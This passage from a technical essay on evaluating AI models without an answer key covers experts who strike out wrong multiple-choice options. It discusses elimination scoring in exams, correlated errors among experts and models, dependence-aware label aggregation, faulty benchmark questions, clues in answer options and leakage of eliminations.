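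The ranking held up even though more than a sixth of the sets lacked the correct category. If such mistakes remove about the same number of hits from every classifier, they lower all the covering rates without changing the order. The measure that uses a model's own confidence was less dependable. On the largest single sets, choosing a classifier by this measure for one training method gave 43% accuracy, compared with 70% when choosing by the covering rate. On the pooled sets, it led to a classifier that was no better than guessing, while the covering rate led to one with 61% accuracy.

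The two studies used different training methods, so their losses aren't directly comparable, but the PLCIFAR10 sets clearly carried more information. The pooled version eliminates about five categories per image, while the CLImage test eliminated one. Pooling also required ten people per image, which is affordable when a worker earns a tenth of a cent per photograph, but few evaluators could pay ten cardiologists to read every case.

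Researchers have since turned to cheaper annotators, such as the AI models that Mai and colleagues used. *CAVA*, from October 2026, still relied on the CLImage labels for its tests on human data.

### Students who eliminate options in exams

Coombs, Milholland and Womer introduced elimination testing for multiple-choice exams in *The Assessment of Partial Knowledge* in 1956. Examinees mark every option they know is wrong and leave the rest. With n options, the usual scoring awards 1/(n − 1) of a point for each wrong option marked and deducts a full point for marking the correct one. Coombs and colleagues found these scores more reliable than those from conventional scoring.

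Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, tried a variant of this in real exams at KU Leuven in Belgium. The 683 students, who were in the first or second year of a master's degree in medicine, each took a 40-question paediatrics exam and an 80-question gynaecology exam, with five options per question. The first-years had elimination in paediatrics and negative marking in gynaecology, and the second-years had the reverse. Under negative marking, students pick a single answer and lose a quarter of a point if it is wrong.

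Nearly all the students used eliminations to express doubt on at least one question, and on average they did so on 15% to 19% of questions. When they did, they most often narrowed the options to two. They left 1% to 5% of questions blank, compared with 6% to 10% under negative marking. With fewer blanks, an evaluator would have to drop fewer hard questions.

The share of questions on which students committed to one answer fell by 9 to 14 percentage points. Vanderoost and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of less guessing, since some of the single answers under negative marking must have come from students torn between two options. They couldn't observe guessing itself, and the two groups were in different years of study, although the result was the same in both courses. Average scores did not differ significantly once the researchers allowed for students' grades, gender and exam date.

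The exam marks give a rough idea of how often students eliminated the correct answer. At the first paediatrics sitting, students using elimination averaged 14.98, or about 75% of the available marks on the 20-point scale that Flemish universities use. They left only one option on 84% of questions. Even if they never eliminated the correct option when they left more than one, they would have had to eliminate it on at least 8% of all questions to get that average. They made nearly four eliminations per question, so at least 2% of their eliminations were wrong. We derived this estimate from the published averages.

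#### A comparison of the two formats

*Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load* (Newton, Furby and colleagues, 2025) compared elimination with picking a single answer on the same questions. Sixty-four science students, recruited online, answered 40 general science questions at roughly school-leaving level, with five options each. Every student answered half the questions in each format. In the elimination format, they gained one point for each wrong option they struck out and lost four for striking out the correct one.

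On average, 65% of students earned credit for a question when they had to pick one answer, and 70% did when they could eliminate options. To earn credit in the elimination format, a student had to strike out at least one option and keep the correct one, so at most 30% of students struck out the correct answer on an average question. The true figure is lower if some students left questions blank.

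Unless many students left the questions blank, the small gap between the formats implies that most of those who would have picked a wrong answer were confident enough to rule out the correct one. If they had recognised that they didn't know the answer, many would have eliminated one or two options and stopped, and far more than 70% of students would have earned credit.

The 30% should not be taken too literally, because the students earned a flat fee and losing points did not reduce their pay. Some questions were also flawed. One question about the location of the heart offers both "In the chest" and "On the left-hand side of the thoracic cavity", so a student could lose credit for eliminating a reasonable answer.

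Students also found elimination tiring. They rated its mental effort at 7.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.8 for single answers, and 78% preferred single answers. A second group, which faced no penalty for wrong eliminations, rated the effort at 6.7. Familiarity may help, since only 53% preferred single answers in a survey of 90 students who had taken real exams in the elimination format. Students in Leuven strongly agreed that elimination took more time. Specialists asked to consider every option will probably have the same complaint. The specialist protocol, in which the expert judges one option at a time, takes much less effort.

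#### How scoring affects what people strike out

Error rates from exams depend on how the examiner scores mistakes. Under the usual rule, on a question with n options, a student gains on average by eliminating any option that has less than a 1 in n chance of being correct. With five options, that includes one the student thinks is 19% likely to be correct.

The scoring in Leuven was more permissive. A student who kept two of the five options, including the correct one, got 3/8 of a point. A student who kept only one got a full point if it was correct and lost a quarter of a point if it was wrong. For a student who thinks two options are equally likely to be correct, choosing one gives an average of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, the same as keeping both. If the student leans even slightly towards one, eliminating the other raises the expected score, even though the eliminated option may have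 nearly a 50% chance of being correct.

Evaluators need experts to be far more cautious than that. An evaluator who pays experts per elimination and wants them to strike out only options with less than a 3% chance of being correct would have to set the penalty for a wrong elimination at about 32 times the reward for a right one. No exam in these studies used a penalty close to that size, so their error rates don't show how careful people can be when the penalty for a mistake is that large.

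### How far this carries over to specialists

Yin and colleagues did not test real specialists. No other study appears to have asked specialists to rule out options on hard questions with known answers and counted how often they ruled out the correct one.

Figures on diagnostic accuracy don't measure how often doctors rule out the true disease. In the emergency cases mentioned earlier, attending physicians gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis about half the time, but in the other half they may still have had the true disease in mind and ranked another one first. A doctor's differential diagnosis, the list of diseases still under consideration, is in effect a candidate set. If dermatologists wrote down such lists for patients whose diagnosis a biopsy later confirmed, researchers could count how often the true disease was missing. They could also compare a classifier's covering rate on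 those lists with its real accuracy, as Wang, Wu and colleagues did for photographs.

Specialists would probably make fewer careless mistakes than people earning a fraction of a cent per image, and they may also know better when to stop eliminating options. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) found that more able examinees were on average better judges of what they knew, and so had more to gain from formats that reward partial knowledge. But the able students in such studies found most of the questions easy. A specialist who sees only questions that nobody can answer may be in the same position as a weaker student in an ordinary exam.

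Specialists will probably also prefer to eliminate familiar and obviously wrong options, because they too know some options better than others. An evaluator can avoid this bias by drawing the option at random, as in the specialist protocol, but specialists may still reject the correct option. If they do so in 10% of the cases where it is drawn, about 3% of their "no" answers on four-option questions will be wrong. In the earlier example, that error rate made a 90% accurate model look 82% accurate. The 10% is close to the rate for CLCIFAR10 workers whose options included the correct name.

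To keep this error below two points, specialists would have to reject the correct option no more than about 2% of the time. The requirement is nearly the same with ten options, because the correct option is drawn less often but each false hit counts for more. To be 95% confident that a panel's rate is below 2%, an evaluator would need to see it judge about 150 known cases without wrongly rejecting a correct option, and those cases would need to be as hard as the real questions.

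## Dependence: experts who share errors with each other or with the model

An evaluator who knows how often experts err can still misestimate the model's accuracy, because the estimate also depends on which answers the experts misjudge. Experts may fail to mark as wrong the same incorrect answers that the model chooses, which biases the estimate. They may also make the same mistakes as each other, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Finally, each expert may have habits that affect every question they judge, which makes the usual confidence interval too narrow.

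### Eliminations that avoid the model's mistakes

The accuracy formula needs r, the share of the model's wrong answers that the eliminations hit, to be 1/(K − 1). With any other r and no wrong eliminations, the average estimate is

1 − (K − 1) × r × (1 − A)

If a model gets 60% of four-option questions right and r is 1/6 instead of 1/3, the estimate is 1 − 3 × 1/6 × 0.4 = 80%. This overestimate can't be detected from the hits alone, because the model would typically produce 20 hits on 300 questions, the same number as a model with 80% accuracy whose errors the experts hit at the chance rate.

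An r of 1/6 is realistic if experts strike out only implausible options. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared the wrong answers of Llama and Qwen models with those of students on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The four smallest models chose the students' least popular wrong option in only 14% to 18% of their errors, so an expert who always struck out that option would have an r of about 1/6. An expert who always struck out the most popular one would have an r of about 0.55, and the model with 60% accuracy would appear to have 34%. The students were not specialists and the models are weak by today's standards, but models of every size tested chose the students' most popular wrong option more often than chance.

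Experts may also hesitate over the same wrong option that misled the model. For example, both the model and a liver specialist could mistake an unusual case of heart failure for cirrhosis. Yin and colleagues expect their specialist protocol to reduce systematic bias substantially, but drawing the option at random doesn't prevent the expert from misjudging it.

Suppose an evaluator makes 400 random queries about the 60% model. About 40 of them will be about a wrong answer that the model chose. If the specialists reject only 20 of these and say "I can't rule it out" to the other 20, the model chose only 20 of the 280 answers they rejected, and its estimated accuracy is 79%. If they instead say "yes" to the other 20, then 20 of the ordinary labels are wrong as well, and measured accuracy on the "yes" questions rises from 60% to 67%. The only warning would be 120 "yes" answers where the evaluator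 expected about 100.

### Advice from a model

An expert who sees the model's answer may be reluctant to strike it out. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured a similar effect in an experiment in which 410 online workers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes. GPT-4's tags had an average F1 score of 0.47 when judged against the tags that most workers chose unaided, but 0.79 when judged against the tags of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Workers adopted the suggestions about as often whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

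Tagging themes is a matter of interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether domain experts would be harder to sway. But even a smaller effect would matter. If seeing the model's answer made experts half as likely to strike it out when it was wrong, r would fall from 1/3 to 1/6.

Hiding the answer doesn't help if the expert consults a similar model. Suppose an expert asks a second model for its answer and strikes out one of the other three options at random. The second model's answer then takes the place of the correct option in the formula, so the evaluator measures how often the two models agree.

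*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. If two models were each 60% accurate and both wrong on 28% of questions, they would agree on about 65% of questions at that average rate, so an estimate based on their agreement would be only 5 points too high. But some pairs were nearly identical. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. If an expert relied on one of them to judge the other, the evaluator would estimate an accuracy close to 100% for a model that was wrong at least a fifth of the time.

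Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. They also found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

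### Combining several experts

An evaluator who asks several experts about the same question has to decide which eliminations to keep. Pooling removes every option that at least one expert struck out. A unanimity rule removes only those that all of them struck out, as in the photograph dataset with ten workers per image. Suppose three experts each strike out the correct option on 4% of questions and each wrong option 60% of the time:

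| Experts needed to remove an option | Correct option survives, independent errors | Correct option survives, identical errors | Wrong option removed, independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (pooling) | 88% | 96% | 94% |
| Two | 99.5% | 96% | 65% |
| Three (unanimity) | 99.99% | 96% | 22% |

Shared errors make pooling safer, because three experts who make the same mistake rule out the correct option only once. But shared errors also remove the benefit of requiring unanimity, which would rule out the correct option on only about 1 question in 16,000 if the experts' errors were independent.

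An evaluator who doesn't know how much the experts' errors overlap can assume the worst case. Pooling loses the correct option on at most 3 × 4% = 12% of questions, and unanimity on at most 4%. Adding the percentage for the chosen method to the covering rate gives an upper limit on accuracy that holds however the errors are related.

Even moderate correlation weakens unanimity considerably. If two experts each strike out the correct option with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that they both do so is

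p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

This is a special case of a formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. When p is 4%, the chance is 0.16% for independent errors and 1.3% for a correlation of 0.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce it to 0.9%, whereas halving each expert's error rate would reduce it to 0.6%. Recruiting more careful experts may therefore help more than recruiting more varied ones. Similarly, in one of the paper's tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

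People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

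k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. On the main dataset, their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Kohli estimates that a human panel of ten has 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This is probably too high, because the estimate comes from drawing ten labels at random from the answers of 100 annotators. Random draws capture how some sentences confuse more people than others, but they can't capture errors shared by particular people, such as three cardiologists who trained at the same hospital.

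### Inferring error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for inferring experts' error rates from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene had errors in patient records in mind. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each expert's error rates by comparing their answers with the guess, then updates the guess, giving more weight to experts who appear more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

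A simplified case shows why this can work without an answer key. Suppose three cardiologists judge whether heart failure is the answer to each question, and each is as likely to confirm it wrongly as to reject it wrongly. If the first two have error rates e₁ and e₂, make their errors independently and agree on a share a₁₂ of questions, then

(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2a₁₂ − 1

The three pairs of cardiologists give three such equations, which is enough to find all three error rates. If each pair agrees on 82% of questions, each cardiologist has an error rate of 10%.

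The equations assume conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, one expert is no more or less likely to make a mistake when another has made it. Suppose the cardiologists still err 10% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each pair then agrees on 91% of questions, and the equations give an error rate of only 4.7%. An evaluator who used that figure to correct the accuracy estimate would account for less than half of the wrong eliminations. If the cardiologists always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every question and their estimated error rate would be zero.

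Adding experts doesn't necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods assuming independence can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges there are, even if each judge does better than chance. It also gives an example with three judges in which such a method uses the correct error rate for each judge but gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, because it counts the same evidence more than once. In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on the main dataset (70.7% against 72.0%).

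Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without knowing who has the disease. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests may share errors because they measure the same thing or because they all miss mild cases. Both reasons could apply to specialists. In a simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the accuracy estimates and made their intervals unreliable. Assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, so an evaluator with three fallible cardiologists shouldn't just treat one cardiologist's judgments as the truth.

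Newer methods model the dependence. *JABER* (2026), for instance, keeps two possible explanations for agreement as judgments come in: the label is right, or the judges share a bias. Agreement alone can't show which is true. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that 60% of models' wrong answers to financial questions were highly consistent, so a check based on consistency would have passed them.

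These methods cannot be used with the specialist protocol, because only one person judges each option. To use them, an evaluator would have to recruit at least three specialists per field.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Disagreement between experts is more informative than agreement. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two experts who disagree can't both be completely right, while complete agreement rules nothing out. If two cardiologists disagree on 12% of yes-or-no queries, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 12% and at least one of them has an error rate of 6% or more. These bounds hold however their errors are related.

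*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the idea to graders who choose among three labels. For every possible count of each label in the answer key, the method checks whether all the graders could meet a required standard. It raises an alarm if they never could. In an example with 25 comparisons, no possible answer key allowed both graders to be at least 50% accurate on every label. The alarm is never false if the test has a valid answer key, but it can't identify which grader is at fault.

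Disagreement alone gives no upper limit on the experts' errors, so an evaluator who wants limits on both sides needs some questions with known answers. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* gives a formula that works for a panel checking the model's answers directly. Suppose the panel approves a share w of the answers. Suppose also that tests have shown that it approves at least a share a of right answers and rejects at least a share b of wrong ones. Then

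(w + b − 1) / b ≤ A ≤ w / a

If w is 82%, a is 95% and b is 90%, the model's accuracy is between 80% and 86%. This range holds however many errors the panel's members share, because a and b describe the panel's overall verdict, such as its majority vote.

The wrong answers in those tests must be as tempting as the model's own. A panel that rejects 90% of randomly chosen wrong options might reject only 70% of the ones a strong model picks, and the lower limit would then be 74%. Evaluators could build the tests from mistakes the model made on questions with known answers.

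With few such questions, a and b are uncertain and the range widens. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to confine a judge's error rates to plausible intervals, then estimates those rates and the model's failure rate together. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, or up to about 30% with answers also grouped by the judge's confidence. The method gives a single estimate, with less noise but some bias.

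### Many questions for each expert

The confidence intervals in earlier sections treat 300 eliminations as independent, which may be wrong if ten experts judge 30 questions each. One expert might eliminate only absurd options and so rarely eliminate the model's answer, while another considers the tempting options and eliminates the model's answer often.

The formula for effective votes also applies here, with questions in place of judges. If hits by the same expert have a correlation of 0.05, each expert's 30 questions count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.05), or about 12, independent questions. The whole set counts as about 122 questions instead of 300. For the running example of 20 hits, the standard error grows from 4.3 to 6.8 percentage points. Even this small correlation implies large differences between experts, with long-run hit rates that vary around 6.7% with a standard deviation of about 5.6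 points.

Spreading the work over more people helps:

| Experts | Questions each | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | 64 |
| 10 | 30 | 122 |
| 30 | 10 | 207 |
| 100 | 3 | 273 |

Giving the same ten experts more questions helps only up to a limit, because at this correlation they can't provide more than 10/0.05 = 200 effective questions. In practice the evaluator won't know the correlation, but can estimate the model's accuracy separately from each expert's judgments and calculate the standard error from the spread of those estimates. With only ten experts, the 95% interval should extend about 2.3 standard errors on either side instead of 2, which in this example gives ±15 points.

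Drawing the options at random removes differences in which options experts choose to strike out, but experts can still differ in how often they reject the correct option.

### Asking the whole panel

Under the specialist protocol, an evaluator can look for specialists' errors without an answer key by sending a small random sample of questions to every specialist. If a question has exactly one correct option, exactly one specialist should say "yes". If nobody does, someone has rejected the correct option. If two or more do, at least one has confirmed a wrong option. Faulty questions, with no correct option or several, can also produce zero or multiple "yes" answers. The specialists should answer separately, because anyone who knows that a colleague has said "yes" can infer that their own answer should be "no".

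Suppose four specialists each judge the same 100 questions. On 88 questions there is one "yes", on 7 there is none, and on 5 there are two. The panel has made at least 12 errors in 400 judgments. At least 7 of its 302 "no" answers are wrong, which is 2.3%. If the same share of eliminations is wrong in the main evaluation, and this share doesn't depend on whether the model is right, the uncorrected formula would underestimate the accuracy of a 90% accurate model by about six points.

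The check misses a question if one specialist rejects the correct option and another confirms a wrong one, since the panel still gives exactly one "yes". If errors are independent, and specialists reject the correct option 8% of the time and confirm each wrong option 3% of the time, this happens on fewer than 1% of questions. But one misleading case can cause both errors. When heart failure looks like cirrhosis, the cardiologist may say "no" and the liver specialist "yes". If all the errors were of this kind, the panel could be wrong on 8% of questions and still pass the check on every one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measured the equivalent problem in pairs of models. Contradictions exposed only 30% to 78% of the errors that the models' outputs shared.

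The sample can also help to measure r if other experts have already struck out options on the same questions. The panel's single "yes" answers serve as a provisional key. If the model got 35 questions wrong by this key, experts eliminating options at the chance rate should have struck out about 12 of those wrong answers, give or take 6. If they struck out only 5, they probably tend to miss the model's mistakes. This test can also be too optimistic, because the provisional key counts the model's answer as correct when the panel and the model choose the same wrong option.

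## Question design: what the answer options must satisfy

The accuracy formula assumes that each question has exactly one correct option. Someone writing an ordinary exam question can ensure this because they know the answer and can choose other options that are wrong. When nobody knows the answer, the options may include no correct answer or more than one.

### Questions with no correct option, or with two

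If the correct answer is missing from a question's K options, the model's answer must be wrong. But if the expert is equally likely to eliminate any of the options, the probability of eliminating the model's answer is only 1/K. The formula multiplies this by K − 1 to estimate the error rate, which gives (K − 1)/K instead of 1, so the estimated accuracy on such questions is 1/K when it should be 0. With four options, if 10% of the questions have this fault, the model's overall estimated accuracy is 2.5 percentage points too high.

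The estimate may still be too low for the evaluator's purpose. If a model gets 80% of the sound questions right, its accuracy on the whole set is 72% and the estimate is 74.5%. For an evaluator who wants to know how the model does on sound questions, the estimate would be 5.5 points too low.

If two options are correct and experts never eliminate either, they must eliminate one of the other K − 2. When the model's answer is wrong, they eliminate it with probability 1/(K − 2) rather than the 1/(K − 1) that the formula assumes, so the formula inflates the error rate by a factor of (K − 1)/(K − 2). If a model picks one of the two correct options 80% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 70% with four options and 77.5% with ten.

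The specialist protocol spreads the damage unevenly. A question with no correct option always gets a "no", so it never enters the ordinary labels and takes up too large a share of the eliminations. A question with two correct options gets a "yes" twice as often as it should. That "yes" also names the model's choice only half the time when the model is right, because the draw may have landed on the other correct option. For 400 queries about four-option questions and a model with 80% accuracy, the averages are:

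| Fault in 10% of questions | "Yes" answers | Accuracy from "yes" answers | Accuracy from "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| No correct option | 90 | 80% | 73% |
| Two correct options | 110 | 73% | 79% |

The difference between the two estimates could show which fault is more common, but with 400 queries it has a standard error of about 6 points, so the evaluator would need several times as many queries to detect the difference.

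### How often benchmark questions are faulty

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sampled questions. The answer key was wrong in 33% of the virology sample, the question was unclear in 14%, and several options were correct in only 4%.

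Errors in a benchmark's answer key don't affect an evaluator who works without the key, so published fault rates tend to overstate the problem for eliminations, although whatever misled the person who wrote the key might also mislead a specialist. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark that is only partly multiple-choice, in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, and most of the faulty answers were simply incorrect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions from this benchmark had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The 689 unsettled questions are more worrying for eliminations, because some of them may have several defensible answers.

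Questions often seem to have more than one correct answer when language models write the wrong options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to look for flaws in 12 benchmarks and several revised versions. The judges found a supposedly wrong option that was correct in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version with added options written by language models. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key says "zero", but one of the added options, "does not change", means the same thing.

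These rates are probably too high. The 10% for MMLU exceeds the 6.49% that human experts found for all faults combined, and even the best single judge agreed with human labels on writing flaws only 82% of the time. Even if 22% of ten-option questions did have two correct options, the estimate from eliminations for a model with 80% accuracy would be only about half a point too low, provided that specialists accept both options. The ordinary labels from the specialist protocol would give an estimate of about 66%.

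The highest rate comes from *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), which audited 1,682 multiple-choice questions about software engineering and found that in 43% the designated answer was wrong or was not the only correct one. In one question, two options both read "I need to run the script again", but the key accepted only one of them. This was another automated review, though it ran the code where necessary. Careful authors can do far better. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual arts, checked a random 400 of its own questions and found equivalent options in three.

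Medical questions have faults too, though the rate is less clear. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from four question sets and found some unanswerable questions, including one from MedQA that refers to a missing summary. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a question that all twelve tested models missed, in which a typo had garbled the correct option, leaving no well-formed right answer, though no clinician confirmed this explanation.

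Automated screening finds only some of these faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flags a question if, for example, models with higher overall scores tend to do worse on it. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions, but the method needs an answer key to score the models. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) uses the probabilities that models give to each option. Experts had marked nine of its 373 MMLU questions as flawed, and each of its signals detected fewer than half of the nine. An evaluator without a key will mostly depend on specialists to report faulty questions, and should check that they aren't also reporting questions that are merely hard.

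### Matching options to specialists

The specialist protocol works best when the options form a fixed list that covers every case without overlap, and each option belongs to one expert's field. The Japanese finance set that Yin and colleagues used comes closest to this, because every report has exactly one of 16 industry labels and financial analysts already specialise by industry. With a fixed list, nobody has to invent wrong options for each report, and the correct option is always included, even if no one knows which it is.

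Medical diagnoses are harder to divide into mutually exclusive options. Long-standing heart failure can scar the liver, so a cardiologist and a liver specialist could each truthfully say that the same patient has a disease in their specialty. The question would have two correct options unless it asked for the underlying cause.

Fields can also be broader than options. Suppose "constrictive pericarditis", a disease of the sac around the heart, replaces the thyroid option in the earlier example, and the cardiologist can say only whether the problem lies in the heart. The cardiologist's judgment then either eliminates both heart diseases or leaves both. If the correct answer is heart failure, no one will strike out pericarditis, so a model that always confuses the two gets no hits and appears perfect. The evaluator can ask about each disease separately if the cardiologist can tell them apart.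 Otherwise it is better to merge them into one "heart" option and report how often the model names the right organ. Yin and colleagues list overlapping fields among the problems to expect in practice but do not test a remedy.

A different bias arises if no one on the panel can judge the thyroid option. The evaluator might draw only from the other three, or draw from all four and discard the thyroid queries, which has the same effect. When one of those three diagnoses is correct, the two wrong ones each have a 1/2 chance of elimination instead of 1/3. On those questions, a model with 80% accuracy would appear to have 70% if it never chose "thyroid", and 100% if all its mistakes were "thyroid". It is safer to keep the thyroid queries and record them as "I can't rule it out". This gives up the point estimate, but the upper limit for experts who can only reject, 1 − Kg, remains valid.

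Adding "none of the above" guarantees a correct option, since it is right whenever all the others are wrong, but it leaves a permanent gap in the panel because no specialist can be responsible for judging it. Rejecting it requires someone to confirm one of the listed answers, and confirming it requires the panel to reject them all.

Including a "none of these" option also changes how models answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questions about long passages and deleted the correct answer to two in every five. Even with "none of these" available, the models chose another option on 10% to 56% of the questions whose correct answer had been deleted. They also wrongly chose "none of these" on 9% to 27% of the questions that still had a correct answer. The models had little or no chance to reason before answering, so these rates may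 be higher than in normal use. Still, an evaluator who adds the option is partly measuring whether a model notices that the correct answer is missing.

### Letting the interface choose

Shuffling the options helps against habits that depend on position. If experts read from the top and strike out the first option they can reject, shuffling makes their choice random among the options they can reject. That choice is uniform over all the wrong options only if the experts can reject every one of them, including the tempting ones. Shuffling doesn't correct habits that depend on content, such as always striking out the silliest option. Checking how often each letter was eliminated won't reveal such a habit, because shuffling spreads the eliminations evenly over A, B, C and D.

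For this reason the annotation software has to choose which option the expert judges. Yin and colleagues recommend drawing the option at random, where the expert can't see or influence the draw. A "skip" button that brings up another option would undo this, because experts would skip the options they found hard, again biasing the eliminations toward easy ones. The software should instead record "I can't rule it out" and move on to the next question.

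### Turning open-ended tasks into options

Many tasks that matter in practice don't come with answer options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some can be rewritten to have them, and give the example of locating a fault in a large software product. The options are the product's components, and the evaluator asks the engineers responsible for a randomly drawn component whether the fault lies there.

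Accuracy then means the share of faults for which the model names the right component. A model could score 90% without being able to explain or repair any of the faults. With four components, it would get 25% by guessing, whereas an engineer who has to find the faulty line of code would almost never guess it. If the model gives a free-form explanation, someone has to decide which component it refers to, and mistakes in that step count as errors by the model.

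The list of components may not satisfy the formula's assumption either. Some faults arise only when two components interact, so both teams or neither might accept responsibility. Others come from an outside supplier's software, which no team covers. Engineers may also be reluctant to admit that a fault is theirs. If they wrongly deny it, they rule out the correct option, the kind of error that most distorts the estimate for a strong model.

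Yu, Bukharin and colleagues converted coding tasks in a way that avoids these problems. They replayed successful attempts by AI agents to find the edit that first made a program pass its tests, then used that edit as the correct option and edits that failed the same tests as the wrong ones. Choosing a working edit is much easier than producing one. They ran six models on the full tasks before the models' final training, and five solved none. Yet the multiple-choice scores of ten such models ranked them in nearly the same order as their performance on full tasks after that training (rank correlation 0.90). The benchmark with so many faulty questions did almost as well, at 0.88, so a test can rank models well even when its accuracy figures mean little.

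This method requires a program that can test every option, and an evaluator who has such a program already has an answer key. Eliminations are for tasks where no such test exists. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an elimination may not be well defined for open-ended problems that are hard to convert into options.

### Clues in the wording of options

Models can often pick the correct option without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, without showing the image or the question. Guessing would give 10%. The paper adds that such shortcuts seem to be more common when language models write the options.

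A model can answer correctly without seeing the question by reasoning from the options, not only by using superficial clues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options and found a mixture of simple shortcuts and more legitimate strategies. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question is probably about recycling. The researchers asked models to guess the missing question and counted a shortcut only when the guess was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

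Models that do see the question can also find the answer by ruling out weak wrong options. To measure the effect, Eltahir and colleagues made this harder by merging the options of five questions about the same passage into one list of 20. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3% for the strongest model and from 70.4% to 46.7% for one of the weakest.

Eliminations can't correct for any of this, because they estimate the accuracy an answer key would have given, including whatever the model gained from clues. Adding absurd options makes each elimination less informative without making the questions harder.

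An evaluator can, however, test for clues without an answer key. If the software drew the eliminated options at random, the evaluator can have the model answer again from the options alone, without the question, and score those answers with the same eliminations. An accuracy estimate well above 1/K means that the options contain clues to the correct answer. With 300 eliminations on four-option questions, the standard error at chance level is 7.5 points, so the estimate would have to reach about 40% to be convincing.

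## Secrecy: what happens if questions or eliminations leak

When evaluators publish a benchmark with its answer key, anyone can use it to score a model, but the answers may end up in later models' training data. Publishing eliminations instead seems to avoid this. In Yin and colleagues' format, each published item contains a question, its shuffled options and the position of one wrong option. Anyone can count a model's hits and estimate its accuracy, but the correct answer isn't in the file.

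With four options, each elimination reveals only 0.42 of the 2 bits needed to identify the correct answer. If specialists make the eliminations and no answer key exists, no key can leak. The evaluator must still keep the "yes" answers from the specialist protocol secret, because they reveal the correct option on about a quarter of the questions.

### Gaming by avoidance

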